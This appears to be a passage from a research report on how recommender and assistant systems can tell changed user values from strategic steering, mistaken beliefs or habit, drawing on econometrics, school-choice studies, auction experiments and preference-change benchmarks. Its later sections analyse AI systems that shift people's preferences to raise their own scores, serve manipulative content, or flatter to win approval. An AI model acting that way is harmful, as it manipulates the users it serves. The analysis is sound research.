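Response shifts seem to be real but modest. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, which detected shifts in 16% of the 4,868 effects they tested. That is about three times what luck would produce at the usual 5% threshold. At least one shift turned up in 130 of the studies (87%), but this share is a weaker guide because each study examined about 32 possible effects. With 32 independent tests at that threshold,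 a study would find at least one shift by luck alone 81% of the time. The typical recalibration was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, so a before-and-after change of that size in a survey of listeners might reflect only a new standard.

Researchers can also ask people to explain their answers. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods, describes patients who judged their health by comparing themselves with people who were worse off, or who adjusted their standard for a good quality of life. All 14 studies inferred response shift, but ten also acknowledged other possible explanations.

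### When reports and behavior agree or conflict

A mismatch between people's reports and their behavior at a single moment is weak evidence that their values changed. In PRISM-X, the AI model that people rated or ranked best was also the one they wrote to first, or wrote to most, in only about 30% to 39% of cases, even though nobody's values had changed between the conversation and the rating. Picking among four models at random would give 25%. People may write more to a model because it is confusing, or write first to whichever one draws their attention. If reports and behavior disagree this much from the start, only a change in the size of the disagreement can be evidence that something happened after launch.

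When people's behavior changes but their reports stay the same, the reports are evidence against a change in values only if such a change would have altered them. A company can check this by also asking people to rate something they have very likely grown tired of, such as last summer's biggest hit. If listeners now rate the hit lower but still rate a good folk song at 8, the survey can evidently detect a lost taste, and the steady 8 is some evidence that they still like folk. If they rate the hit as highly as ever, they may just be repeating their old answers. People should give the second rating without seeing the first.

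When people's reports and behavior change together, this is evidence that their values changed to the extent that nothing else could have caused both changes. A listener who skips songs to steer the app may also choose her answers for the same reason. Sorting people by their choices can also make reports and behavior agree, as it did with the listeners who all rated folk at 5. A lower rating is much better evidence of a lost taste if an independent researcher collects it, the comparison is between randomly assigned groups, and answers to other questions suggest that people still use the scale the same way.

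Reports are most useful for detecting habit, because habit and a change in values can lead to the same test choices. Suppose one listener skips banjo songs automatically and another has lost her taste for them. If both hear a good banjo song all the way through and rate it straight afterward, the first should still enjoy it and the second should not. Neither has to predict how she would feel or remember how she used to feel. The company needs each listener's spring rating of a similar song for comparison. It should rely on the first rating after a long break, because hearing one good song could begin to revive a faded taste.

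## Can a model of strategic response recover people's values?

A company can also leave people's strategies in place and try to infer the values behind them. It models how someone with given values would respond to the system's rules, then works backward from people's behavior to their values. Economists call such a model structural because it represents values, beliefs and strategy separately.

For the folk listener, the forward calculation is the rule log-odds = m·v + g, so the reverse is

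v = (log-odds − g) / m

In autumn she plays half the folk songs, so the log-odds are 0. Suppose the company knows that m, her trust in the suggestions, is still 0.5. If it also knows that g is −1, it can calculate that v is 2, as it was in spring, so her values haven't changed. If it assumes g is −0.5, it calculates that v is 1, and she seems to have lost half her taste for folk. If it ignores strategy and sets g to 0, it calculates that v is 0, and she seems to have lost all of it.

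The size of g depends on what she believes about the app:

g = −γ · (how much she thinks a play raises the chance of a flood) · (how much she minds a flood)

If γ is ½ and she values a flood at −2, then g is −1 if she thinks a play raises the chance of a flood from 0 to 100%, and −0.5 if she thinks it raises the chance by 50 percentage points. The company can find the true effect in its own system. If the true effect is 50 points but she believes it is 100, a company that assumes she knows the truth will set g to −0.5 and conclude that she has lost half her taste, when she has only overestimated how strongly the app reacts. The company also needs to know her patience and her dislike of floods, which is itself one of her values.

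### School applications as lotteries

Economists have used this approach to study how families apply to public schools. Many cities ask families to rank schools, then offer each school's seats to children who ranked it first before considering anyone else. Under this rule, called immediate acceptance or the Boston mechanism, a family that ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find its second choice already full. A family can therefore do better by ranking a less popular school first.

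Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, studied elementary school applications in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which uses a version of this rule. They treat each possible ranking as a lottery that gives a family some chance of a place at each school. Let v be the list of values a family places on the schools, and L_R the list of chances it believes ranking R will give. If the family submits R, then

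v · L_R ≥ v · L_R′ for every other ranking R′

where v · L_R multiplies the value of each school by the chance of getting in and adds up the results. The ranking may not show which school the family likes best, but it limits how much the family can value one school relative to another.

For example, children who paid full price for lunch had on average a 22% chance of a place at the Graham & Parks school if they ranked it first, and almost none if they ranked it second. At Baldwin, also a popular school, their chances were 49% and 3%. Suppose a family considers only these two schools, and getting neither is worth zero. Ranking Graham & Parks first is worth 0.22 times its value plus about 0.02 times the value of Baldwin. Ranking Baldwin first is worth 0.49 times the value of Baldwin. A family that ranks Baldwin first may therefore appear to prefer it, but could value Graham & Parks up to 2.1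 times as much.

Agarwal and Somaini describe two kinds of evidence that can narrow this range and show how values vary across families. One is a change in the odds while preferences stay the same. Suppose Graham & Parks adds a classroom, which raises the chance of getting a first-choice place there from 22% to 33% and leaves the odds at Baldwin unchanged. A family now has reason to rank Graham & Parks first if it likes the school at least 1.4 times as much as Baldwin, instead of 2.1 times. The additional families who rank it first must like it between 1.4 and 2.1 times as much as Baldwin. With enough such changes, an analyst could work out the whole distribution of values, but cities seldom provide enough of them.

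The other kind of evidence comes from something that shifts how much a family wants a school by a known amount. Agarwal and Somaini use distance, and measure the value of each school in miles of travel. They compare families who live at different distances to see how many find a school worth an extra mile. This assumes that families with a special liking for a school haven't moved closer to it. Agarwal and Somaini found no sign that admission priorities affected house prices, but they leave a full model of how families choose where to live for later research.

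Both kinds of evidence require knowing what odds families believed they faced, which the Cambridge records don't show. Agarwal and Somaini therefore estimated values under several assumptions about those beliefs. The table gives their estimates for Graham & Parks, in miles, relative to the average Cambridge school.

| Assumption about families | Full-price lunch | Free or reduced-price lunch |
|---|---|---|
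| They rank schools in their true order | 1.29 | 0.40 |
| They know the current odds | 1.93 | −0.20 |
| They go by last year's odds | 1.89 | −0.19 |
| They know only the average odds for all children | 1.85 | 0.47 |

The estimates are nearly the same under all three strategic assumptions for families who pay full price for lunch, but they vary for families whose children get free or reduced-price lunch. The two negative estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.33 and 0.52. Cambridge reserves seats for children who get free or reduced-price lunch, so they had an 82% chance of getting into Graham & Parks if they ranked it first. If their families knew this and still seldom applied, they must not have liked the school much. If the families thought their odds were the same as everyone else's, they may have liked the school but not applied because they thought admission was unlikely.

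A model's fit to the applications can't show which assumption is right. The model in which families know the current odds could explain 97% of the rankings, but Agarwal and Somaini show that nearly any ranking is the best one for some set of values. They also estimated a model in which some families rank schools in their true order, and put the share of such families at about a third. To do this, they had to assume that these families and the strategic ones have the same range of tastes. Without an assumption like this, an analyst who sees only the rankings can't tell a difference in strategy from a difference in taste.

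### What families believed about their chances

Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2021), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, interviewed the parents or guardians of 417 students about to enter ninth grade in New Haven, Connecticut, which used the Boston mechanism or a close relative of it. They asked each family to estimate its child's chances of admission under hypothetical applications, then compared these estimates with the true odds.

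Families' estimates of their child's chances of admission were off by 37 percentage points on average. They were too pessimistic about the school they ranked first, by 12 points, and too optimistic about the school they ranked second, by 30 points. Most didn't realize how much ranking a school second lowers a child's chances of getting in. Only 21% correctly answered a question about this, worse than guessing among the three possible answers, though only 5% called the process difficult.

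Families acted on these beliefs. Among families with the same true odds, those whose estimates were in the top quarter were 17 percentage points more likely to rank their favorite school first than those in the bottom quarter. Among families with the same beliefs, the true odds made no detectable difference. Thirty-two percent of applicants ranked another school above their favorite, apparently for strategic reasons. Nearly half of them were mistaken, because they would have had better odds at their favorite than at the school they put first.

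An analyst who assumes that families know the odds will interpret many of these mistakes as preferences. Kapor and colleagues found that this assumption reversed their conclusion about whether New Haven should switch to deferred acceptance, a rule under which families do best by ranking schools in their true order. When they used the survey of beliefs, they estimated that the switch would benefit the average family as much as cutting 3.9 miles from each trip to school. When they assumed accurate beliefs instead, the switch appeared to harm the average family by the equivalent of 1.8 miles.

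The survey interviews took place after families had learned which school their child got into, so some may have revised their memories to suit the result. Only 72% of applicants correctly named the school they had ranked first. But Kapor and colleagues found no significant evidence that getting a place changed which school families named as their favorite, and the main conclusions held when they excluded families who misremembered. They could also ask about only a few possible applications, so they used a model of how people form beliefs to fill in the rest. The model allowed for differences in families' general optimism and in their errors about particular schools.

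### Bidders who are still learning

Another approach is to judge people by how well they did, without assuming they could predict what would happen. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) applies this idea to the auctions in which advertisers compete for space beside search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, higher bids generally win better positions, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Advertisers can often profit by bidding less than a click is worth to them, so their bids don't directly reveal their values.

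Earlier methods assumed that bidders had reached an equilibrium, in which each is already making the best response to the others. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that a bidder has little regret about not having kept to the best single bid. A value v fits the record with regret of at most ε if, for every fixed bid b′,

average profit from the actual bids ≥ average profit from always bidding b′ − ε

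Suppose an advertiser gets 10 clicks an hour for $10. A higher fixed bid would have brought 14 clicks for $18, and a lower one 6 clicks for $4. If the advertiser has no regret, neither alternative would have left it better off. Where v is the value of a click in dollars, 10v − 10 must then be at least 14v − 18, so a click is worth at most $2. The same comparison with the lower bid shows that a click is worth at least $1.50. Allowing regret of up to $1 an hour widens the range to between $1.25 and $2.25.

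Unlike the no-regret listener's choices, an advertiser's choices can show how large the rewards are, because the analyst knows how many clicks each alternative bid would have brought and how much it would have cost. The analyst can therefore measure the value of a click in money.

Nekipelov and colleagues tried the method on data from Microsoft's search ads. They estimated that advertisers typically bid well below what a click was worth to them, commonly by as much as 40%. Within each advertiser's account, bids on some ads had almost no regret, but bids on the rest, a large share, had more, which suggests that the advertiser was still learning. The method assumes that bidders understand the auction's rules and that a click's value to each of them stays the same, but it doesn't require them to predict their rivals correctly.

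### Tests against known values

Nobody knew what a click was worth to Microsoft's advertisers, so the estimates could have been far off without anyone noticing. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) tested such methods in a laboratory auction where the experimenters had chosen the values. The 120 participants played in groups of five, and each game lasted 25 minutes, with one auction per second. The experimenters assigned the five players in each group different values per click: 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins. The researchers then tried to recover these values from the bids in the second half of the game, when players had had time to learn.

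Half the groups used the generalized second-price rule, the payment rule common in search advertising. The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, under which a player's best bid is always exactly what a click is worth to them. Equilibrium methods should do well under this rule, because players can find their best bid without predicting anyone else's behavior. But players never settled on a bid, even when the experimenters told them their values. In every version of the game, they changed their bids more and more often as time went on.

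Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the typical error was 23.4% of the true value, both for assuming that players bid their true values on average and for choosing the value with the least regret. Under the search-advertising rule, the least-regret method had an error of 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Its advantage was statistically significant only over the method with the 30.6% error, which looks for values that would make the observed bids an equilibrium. In 87% of the auctions, no such values existed until the researchers slightly adjusted the bids.

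All the methods did worst with players who had a low value per click. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the typical error was around 40% for players with the lowest value and 13% for those with the highest. Low-value players tended to bid too much, so the methods overestimated their values. The experimenters had assigned the values at random, so these players did not start out less rational than the others. Nisan and Noti suggest that winning only the worst positions frustrated these players, and that they kept trying to do better.

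Even in a laboratory, "true value" means the value that the experimenter assigned. The experimenters controlled how many coins a click paid, but not how much a player enjoyed beating the others. A player who bid too much because she wanted to win valued something besides the coins, so a high estimate of her value would be partly right.

In a companion paper, Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, suggest a way to allow for imperfect play. Instead of choosing the value with the least regret, they average all the possible values, giving less weight to those that would imply more regret:

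estimate = Σ x · exp(−λ · regret(x)) / Σ exp(−λ · regret(x))

Here x is a possible value, and λ is how strongly the analyst expects people to avoid regret. When λ is very large, the formula returns the value with the least regret. When λ is zero, it returns the average of all possible values, regardless of people's behavior.

In one of Nisan and Noti's examples, people played a game 200 times. A player chooses Up or Down while an opponent chooses Left or Right. Down pays the player 9 if the opponent chooses Left and 10 if the opponent chooses Right. Up pays x against Left and nothing against Right. Nisan and Noti pretended not to know x and tried to infer it from a session in which opponents chose Left 68% of the time and players chose Up 11% of the time.

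The equilibrium method assumes that players were indifferent between Up and Down. Down's average payoff was 9.32 and Up's was 0.68 times x, so x should be 13.7. Among whole numbers, 13 gives the least regret, at 0.12 per round. But if x were 10, players would have lost only a little by playing as they did (a regret of 0.33), whereas if x were 16, they would have lost much more by choosing Up so seldom (1.47). Low values are therefore more plausible than high ones, and the weighted average with λ = 3 is 10.2, close to the true value of 10.

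The method also did better across the full set of experiments. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in each game's units.

| Experiment | Equilibrium methods | Least regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Search-advertising auctions | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Guessing 33 coins for every auction player, regardless of their bids, would have given a typical error of 8.5. Both equilibrium methods did worse than that under the search-advertising rule. Quantal regret did much better, coming within 6 coins of the true value for 82% of players under both payment rules, compared with 42% to 62% for the equilibrium methods.

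Some of the improvement may come from the averaging itself, which pulls estimates toward the middle of the range the analyst considers. This helps if the true values lie near the middle and hurts if they don't. In the two-player games, Nisan and Noti found that the advantage remained when they changed the range, and in both experiments it held for a wide range of λ. The method still assumes that each player had one fixed value.

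### From schools and auctions to value learners

The operator of a value learner, like a school district or an auctioneer, controls the rules and can work out their effects. Agarwal and Somaini calculated the odds of school assignments in Cambridge by repeatedly drawing new sets of applications from the real ones and rerunning the assignment. A music company could similarly rerun its recommender with one play changed to a skip and see how the next week's suggestions differ. This would show the actual effect of a play, but not the effect the listener expects.

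An app's users probably know even less about its rules than New Haven's families knew about theirs. Agarwal and Somaini contrast Cambridge, which publishes its assignment plan and has used it for years, with Charlotte, North Carolina, where the district did not make its exact rules clear. When Charlotte redrew its neighborhood boundaries, the quality of the schools that families ranked did not change in response that year. Most recommenders are more like Charlotte than Cambridge, so a company that assumes users respond to its true rules may mistake sincere choices for strategic ones, and the reverse.

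Frequent changes to the rules make this worse. In Cambridge, most of the estimates hardly depended on whether families went by this year's odds or last year's, because the odds were fairly stable. But an app may update its recommender many times a year. Some users will then respond to the current rule, others to one the company dropped months ago, and others to a false claim they read online.

Judging people by their regret doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the app has stopped flooding listeners with folk, but the folk listener doesn't know this and skips every folk song. Under the app's true rule, she would have done better to play them unless she dislikes folk, so under the least-regret method we would conclude that she dislikes it.

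The app also has no equivalent of money. Suppose always playing folk would have given a listener 20 more good songs and 5 more folk-heavy weeks. If she has no regret about skipping, she must dislike a folk-heavy week at least 4 times as much as she likes a good song. This limits the ratio of the two values but not the size of either. The same limit would hold if her liking for folk and her dislike of folk-heavy weeks both halved.

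All these methods also assume that people's values don't change during estimation. This assumption is the most harmful one for telling adapted behavior apart from changed values, because it makes the methods attribute a change in values to something else. Suppose the folk listener is still steering with g at −1, but her v falls from 2 to 1. Her log-odds drop from 0 to −0.5, and she plays 38% of the folk songs instead of 50%. If the company holds v at 2 and lets g vary, it will estimate that g has fallen to −1.5 and conclude that she is steering harder. If it holds g fixed and lets v vary, it will get the right answer, but only because her strategy didn't change.

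Telling people what their actions will do can reduce the uncertainty about their beliefs. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to lending. When a bank publishes its rules, applicants can change their finances before they apply, and two people who started out very differently may look identical to the bank. The paper's bank instead doesn't disclose its rules until it has seen a person's original application. If it turns her down, it recommends several changes and tells her the chance of approval after each one. She can then make one of the changes or none.

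Her choice then shows how much she minds the effort. Suppose her chance of approval is now 20%. Paying off a small debt would raise it to 50% and take 1 unit of effort, while paying off a large one would raise it to 70% and take 3. Let α be the increase in her chance of approval that would just make up for one unit of effort. If she pays off the small debt, she prefers that to doing nothing, so 0.5 − α > 0.2 and α is less than 0.3. She also prefers it to paying off the large debt, so 0.5 − α > 0.7 − 3α and α is more than 0.1. By observing many applicants, the bank can estimate how α varies and predict how people would respond to a different lending rule.

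The bank has told applicants the odds, so it doesn't have to guess what they believe. But Vo and colleagues assume that applicants believe the bank and consider only the changes it recommends. They also assume that the bank knows how much effort each change takes, and that α follows a particular bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. A music app could similarly tell a listener, "If you play this, about three in ten of next week's songs will be folk. If you skip it, about two in ten will be." Her response would be much easier to interpret than an ordinary skip, if the statement was true and she believed it.

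### Changing the rules to test the model

The strongest check on a structural model is to change the rules, predict the new behavior with values held fixed, and see whether the prediction fails. Suppose the music company halves the effect of a single play on later suggestions and makes sure listeners know. The three estimates of v fit the 50% play rate equally well, but they give different predictions for behavior after the change.

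| What the company has concluded | v | g before the change | Play rate before | Effect of a play halved | Effect of a play removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste is intact | 2 | −1 | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| She has lost half her taste | 1 | −0.5 | 50% | 56% | 62% |
| She has lost all her taste | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The company has to choose a change for which the explanations predict different responses. A one-time bonus for playing a folk song would be useless, because every explanation predicts the same response to it. The company also has to record its predictions in advance, since some version of the model will fit almost any result.

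Economists often can't run this check. Rawat and Rust compare structural models to crash tests because a government can use them to try out a policy on a computer before adopting it. They describe a model of Danish car ownership that predicted the effects of lower taxes on new cars, although the tax had always been high and had seldom varied. Such a model is useful because there is little earlier variation to learn from, but this also leaves little past evidence for testing its predictions.

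Boston provided a rare opportunity to test the forecasts of structural models. In 2013, the city was considering several plans that would change which schools each family could apply to. An early version of *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* explains that researchers used structural models to forecast the results at the request of the mayor and the school district, and updated these forecasts before the new plan took effect. In the later version, Pathak and Shi (2018) compared the forecasts with what families did.

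The models did not consistently beat a much simpler rule of thumb, mostly because they relied on forecasts of who would apply, and those forecasts were wrong. When Pathak and Shi supplied the applicants' true characteristics, the models consistently did better than the rule of thumb. Refitting the models to applications made after the reform did not significantly improve their accuracy.

The refitting result is the most relevant for a value learner. If the reform had changed what families wanted, a model fitted to the new applications should have predicted them noticeably better than one fitted to the old. Since it didn't, families' preferences probably stayed much the same. The result is weaker evidence about models of strategy, because Boston had used deferred acceptance since 2005, so families had no reason to disguise their preferences. Barcelona, where families could benefit from applying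 strategically, is a closer parallel. Economists fitted a model to applications from 2006, and it also matched those from 2007, after the city had redrawn its school zones.

Beliefs still affect people's choices when strategy brings no reward. In *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues show that families' beliefs about their chances of admission affect how they search for schools, even when they can safely rank schools in their true order of preference. Likewise, a listener who no longer fears a flood of recommendations may still not look for new folk songs if she expects to find only dull covers.

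If a prediction fails, the company can't immediately conclude that values have changed. Suppose the folk listeners' taste is intact according to the company's model, but their play rate stays at 50% after the company halves the effect of a play. They may have lost their taste for folk, be skipping out of habit, or not have heard about the new rule. To check the last possibility, the company can change the rule for everyone but announce it to only a random half. If the play rate rises to 62% among listeners who heard the announcement and stays at 50% among the others, the model was right about their values, and the others are still responding to the old rule. If both groups stay at 50%, ignorance of the change can't fully explain the failure, but lost taste, habit and disbelief in the announcement all remain possible.

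## What should a system do while it cannot tell?

While a company works out why people's behavior has changed, its system still has to act. It can treat the new behavior as evidence of new values or keep serving people according to its old estimate of their values, and either choice can be wrong.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. An assistant that treats every new request as a change in her values will abandon her plan at the first craving, but one that never does may still refuse years later, when she has recovered and no longer wants the rule.

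Even when a change is real, a system may have reason not to follow it. In the kidney experiment, some people relied on fewer facts in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should adopt the later answers if they reflect better-formed preferences, but perhaps not if people have stopped considering all the information.

A system that updates too readily can appear to be succeeding. Suppose a music app is better at choosing hits than folk songs, so people finish 80% of the hits it suggests but only 60% of the folk songs. If the app treats each skipped folk song as evidence that the listener no longer likes folk, it will play more hits and its completion rate will rise. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the resulting incentive for recommenders to shift people's preferences toward whatever is easier to satisfy. After a year of hits, the listener may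 lose her taste for folk, making the app's originally mistaken inference correct.

Much of the variation in people's behavior is temporary. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites an analysis of Reddit data in which 72% to 74% of the variance in 26 traits was within individuals rather than between them. That share includes measurement noise, but it is a good reason not to treat every shift as lasting.

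Larger changes also happen. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again about two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Values probably changed less often than this, because some people may just have learned what they enjoy.

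### Update, hold or ask

Suppose the folk listener has begun to skip songs. The app can update its estimate and play less folk, keep its estimate and carry on as before, or ask her what has changed and apply the right remedy. The table gives invented figures for how much worse off each option would leave her than applying the right remedy immediately.

| Policy | Her values changed | Her beliefs changed | She is steering the app |
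|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Hold | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask | c | c | c |

Cutting folk does the most harm to a listener who has only stopped trusting the suggestions, while keeping it is mostly a nuisance. The harm from asking her, c, is only the interruption, assuming for now that she answers accurately.

If p_V, p_B and p_S are the probabilities of a change in values, a change in beliefs and steering, the expected costs are:

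update = 10·p_B + 6·p_S

hold = 4·p_V + 2·(p_B + p_S)

ask = c

| Values (p_V) | Beliefs (p_B) | Steering (p_S) | Cost of updating | Cost of holding | Ask if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 41.25% | 41.25% | 6.60 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 2.40 | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.80 | 3.80 | 0.80 |

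The first row uses Li and colleagues' 17.5% as a rough starting estimate. Her skipping is some evidence that she has lost the taste, so it should raise that figure. But if belief change and steering are equally likely, p_V must exceed 60% for updating to be better than holding. Asking is also most valuable at about that point, because the expected loss from guessing is greatest there.

If the app can't ask, it needs to know more than how likely it is that her values changed. In the two rows with p_V at 60%, it should hold if the alternative is a change in beliefs and update if the alternative is steering.

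Dishonest answers make asking less useful. Suppose all three explanations are equally likely, and a listener who is steering would claim to have lost her taste to keep the floods away. The app couldn't distinguish her from someone who really had lost it, which adds 2 to the expected loss from asking. It should then ask only if c is below 0.67.

*Value of Information* (2026) proposes the same kind of rule for AI agents: ask the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the burden of asking it, and act immediately if no question is worth asking. People may do something similar. *Act or Clarify* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would choose with full information.

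### When the system can change what people want

These calculations treat the listener's values as fixed while the app decides, but the app's decision may change them. Carroll and colleagues model this by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. They add a cognitive state θ, covering anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and each action can change both the world and θ.

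The difficulty is deciding which reward function should count. Bob, the man whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories, has these rewards at each step:

| Bob's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Showing Bob conspiracy theories puts him in the influenced state at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to the natural state. Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time. Over three steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 30. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so a system that plans only two steps ahead does nothing.

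Planning less far ahead doesn't always prevent unwanted influence. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases people at first but later leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead serves the clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead can predict the disillusionment and avoid causing it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a system could pursue. In their example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life, which shows why respecting someone's original wishes can also go wrong.

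| Objective | What the system maximizes | What it does to natural Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, judged by the person's wants at that step | Influences him | Can reward changing people's wants |
| Final reward | Every step, judged by the person's wants at the end | Influences him | Ignores earlier objections entirely |
| Initial reward | Every step, judged by the person's wants at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in old wants, and pushes Derek into poetry |
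| Natural shifts reward | Each step, judged by what the person would have wanted without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving those wants, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how wants would naturally develop | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Leaves him alone | Still serves clickbait |
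| Privileged reward | Every step, judged by one reward function chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no version of the person ranks below inaction, and that can't be improved for one version without hurting another | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommenders trained on clicks, and final reward to language models trained on people's judgments of finished answers. Training on such judgments may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since flattery can win a favorable judgment. Initial reward resembles learning what someone wants once and then optimizing for it. Relearning it later doesn't necessarily help, because once Bob has been influenced, he would ask for more of the same.

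The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often. But the problem remains even when Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes it. The same numbers describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but welcomes the nudges once she is energized. A rule based only on these numbers can't encourage Diana while leaving Bob alone.

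### Whose reward function changed?

As a working definition, Carroll and colleagues take a person's reward function in a given cognitive state to be whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method returns when used to learn how the person would judge each possible outcome at that time. They adopt this definition because they doubt anyone will ever have access to a person's "true reward function," if there is one. They acknowledge that current methods mix in beliefs, biases and passing conditions such as hunger. In their view, a change in beliefs alone generally shouldn't count as a change in reward, but under their definition it can count as one if the learning method can't separate beliefs from reward.

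Strategic adaptation can also count as a change in the reward function by this definition. If a method treats the folk listener's skips as dislike, it will infer a lower reward for folk in autumn than in spring, even if she likes folk as much as ever and is only trying to prevent a flood of folk songs. A structural model that correctly accounted for her strategy would infer no change.

This matters for choosing among the eight objectives. The app would have to decide whether to serve her spring reward function or her autumn one, even though her values had not changed. Neither choice would fix the update rule that made her skip songs.

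Carroll and colleagues describe a related problem they call strategic voting. Natural Bob could prevent his conversion by exaggerating how much he would hate it, influenced Bob could exaggerate in return, and their claims would escalate without limit. The folk listener has the same incentive to exaggerate when she answers the app's questions.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging AI systems by how they influence people's preferences over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether the changes rest on good information. This is a better goal than satisfying whatever someone wants in the moment. But a system that tried to manage changes in preferences could mistake behavior meant to steer it for a changed preference, and try to correct a change that never happened.

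### Can assistants notice a change?

Recent tests of AI assistants examine the simpler skill of noticing that someone's preference has changed. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins with a study of how people want assistants to respond. Three annotators judged each of 500 dialogues across five languages. In each dialogue, the user's preference was established, uncertain, or revised by newer evidence.

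| Preferred response | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Drop the old preference and adjust | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People rarely wanted the system to ask about a settled preference. But when newer evidence contradicted the old preference, two-thirds of the choices favored asking, checking or offering options, and only about a quarter favored adjusting immediately.

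Dey and colleagues then tested eight language models with simulated users. The models' replies took an acceptable approach 83% of the time for established preferences, but only 37% for uncertain ones and 48% for revised ones. When the models only had to pick from four replies, two of them acceptable, they succeeded 82% of the time for uncertain preferences and 84% for revised ones. When writing their own replies, they tended to act on the old preference, and giving them the user's full preference history hardly helped. Training four of the models to match their approach to people's preferences worked better, with an overall rate of 65.5%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

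Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 25 models. Their benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. The users mention events that have changed their preferences, such as becoming a chief executive, without saying at the time what they now prefer. The best model chose the right reply from five options 52.8% of the time. Scores were low partly by design, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history. But all 25 models, when wrong, chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence stating the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

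In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. They constructed 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appeared, disappeared or changed between tasks. With access to the full history, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50% of attempts, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 34% of tasks. Claude models averaged 46.0 on personalization but 27.4 on tasks that required noticing missing information and finding it by asking the user or exploring. Even when given the correct preferences, they averaged only 51.2, which means that many failures had nothing to do with detecting change.

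Newer models may do better on all three benchmarks, but a perfect score wouldn't show that an assistant could tell changed values from steering or false beliefs. The researchers wrote the preference changes into their simulated users. Dey and colleagues' scripts, for example, specify the old preference, the new one and when the change takes effect. So on these benchmarks, an assistant that interpreted every real shift as a new preference would always be right about the cause.

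The scripts can also combine causes that this report separates. One of Dey and colleagues' examples is a change from no dietary restrictions to a low-sodium diet. The user might like salty food as much as ever but have learned that it is bad for her. An assistant choosing tonight's recipe doesn't need to know whether her tastes have changed, but it would need to if her doctor later said that salt was safe for her.

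A more demanding benchmark could have three simulated users stop ordering from the same Thai restaurant. One would be tired of the food, another would wrongly believe that the kitchen had got worse, and the third would fear that one order would lead the assistant to suggest Thai food for a week. The benchmark would score the assistant on whether it found the cause and chose the right remedy, and would penalize unnecessary questions.

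### Asking, undoing and editing

Asking the user can work well if the assistant is selective. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that lists what a user might want, simulates answers to possible questions, and asks a question only if the expected improvement is enough to justify asking. On simulated household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

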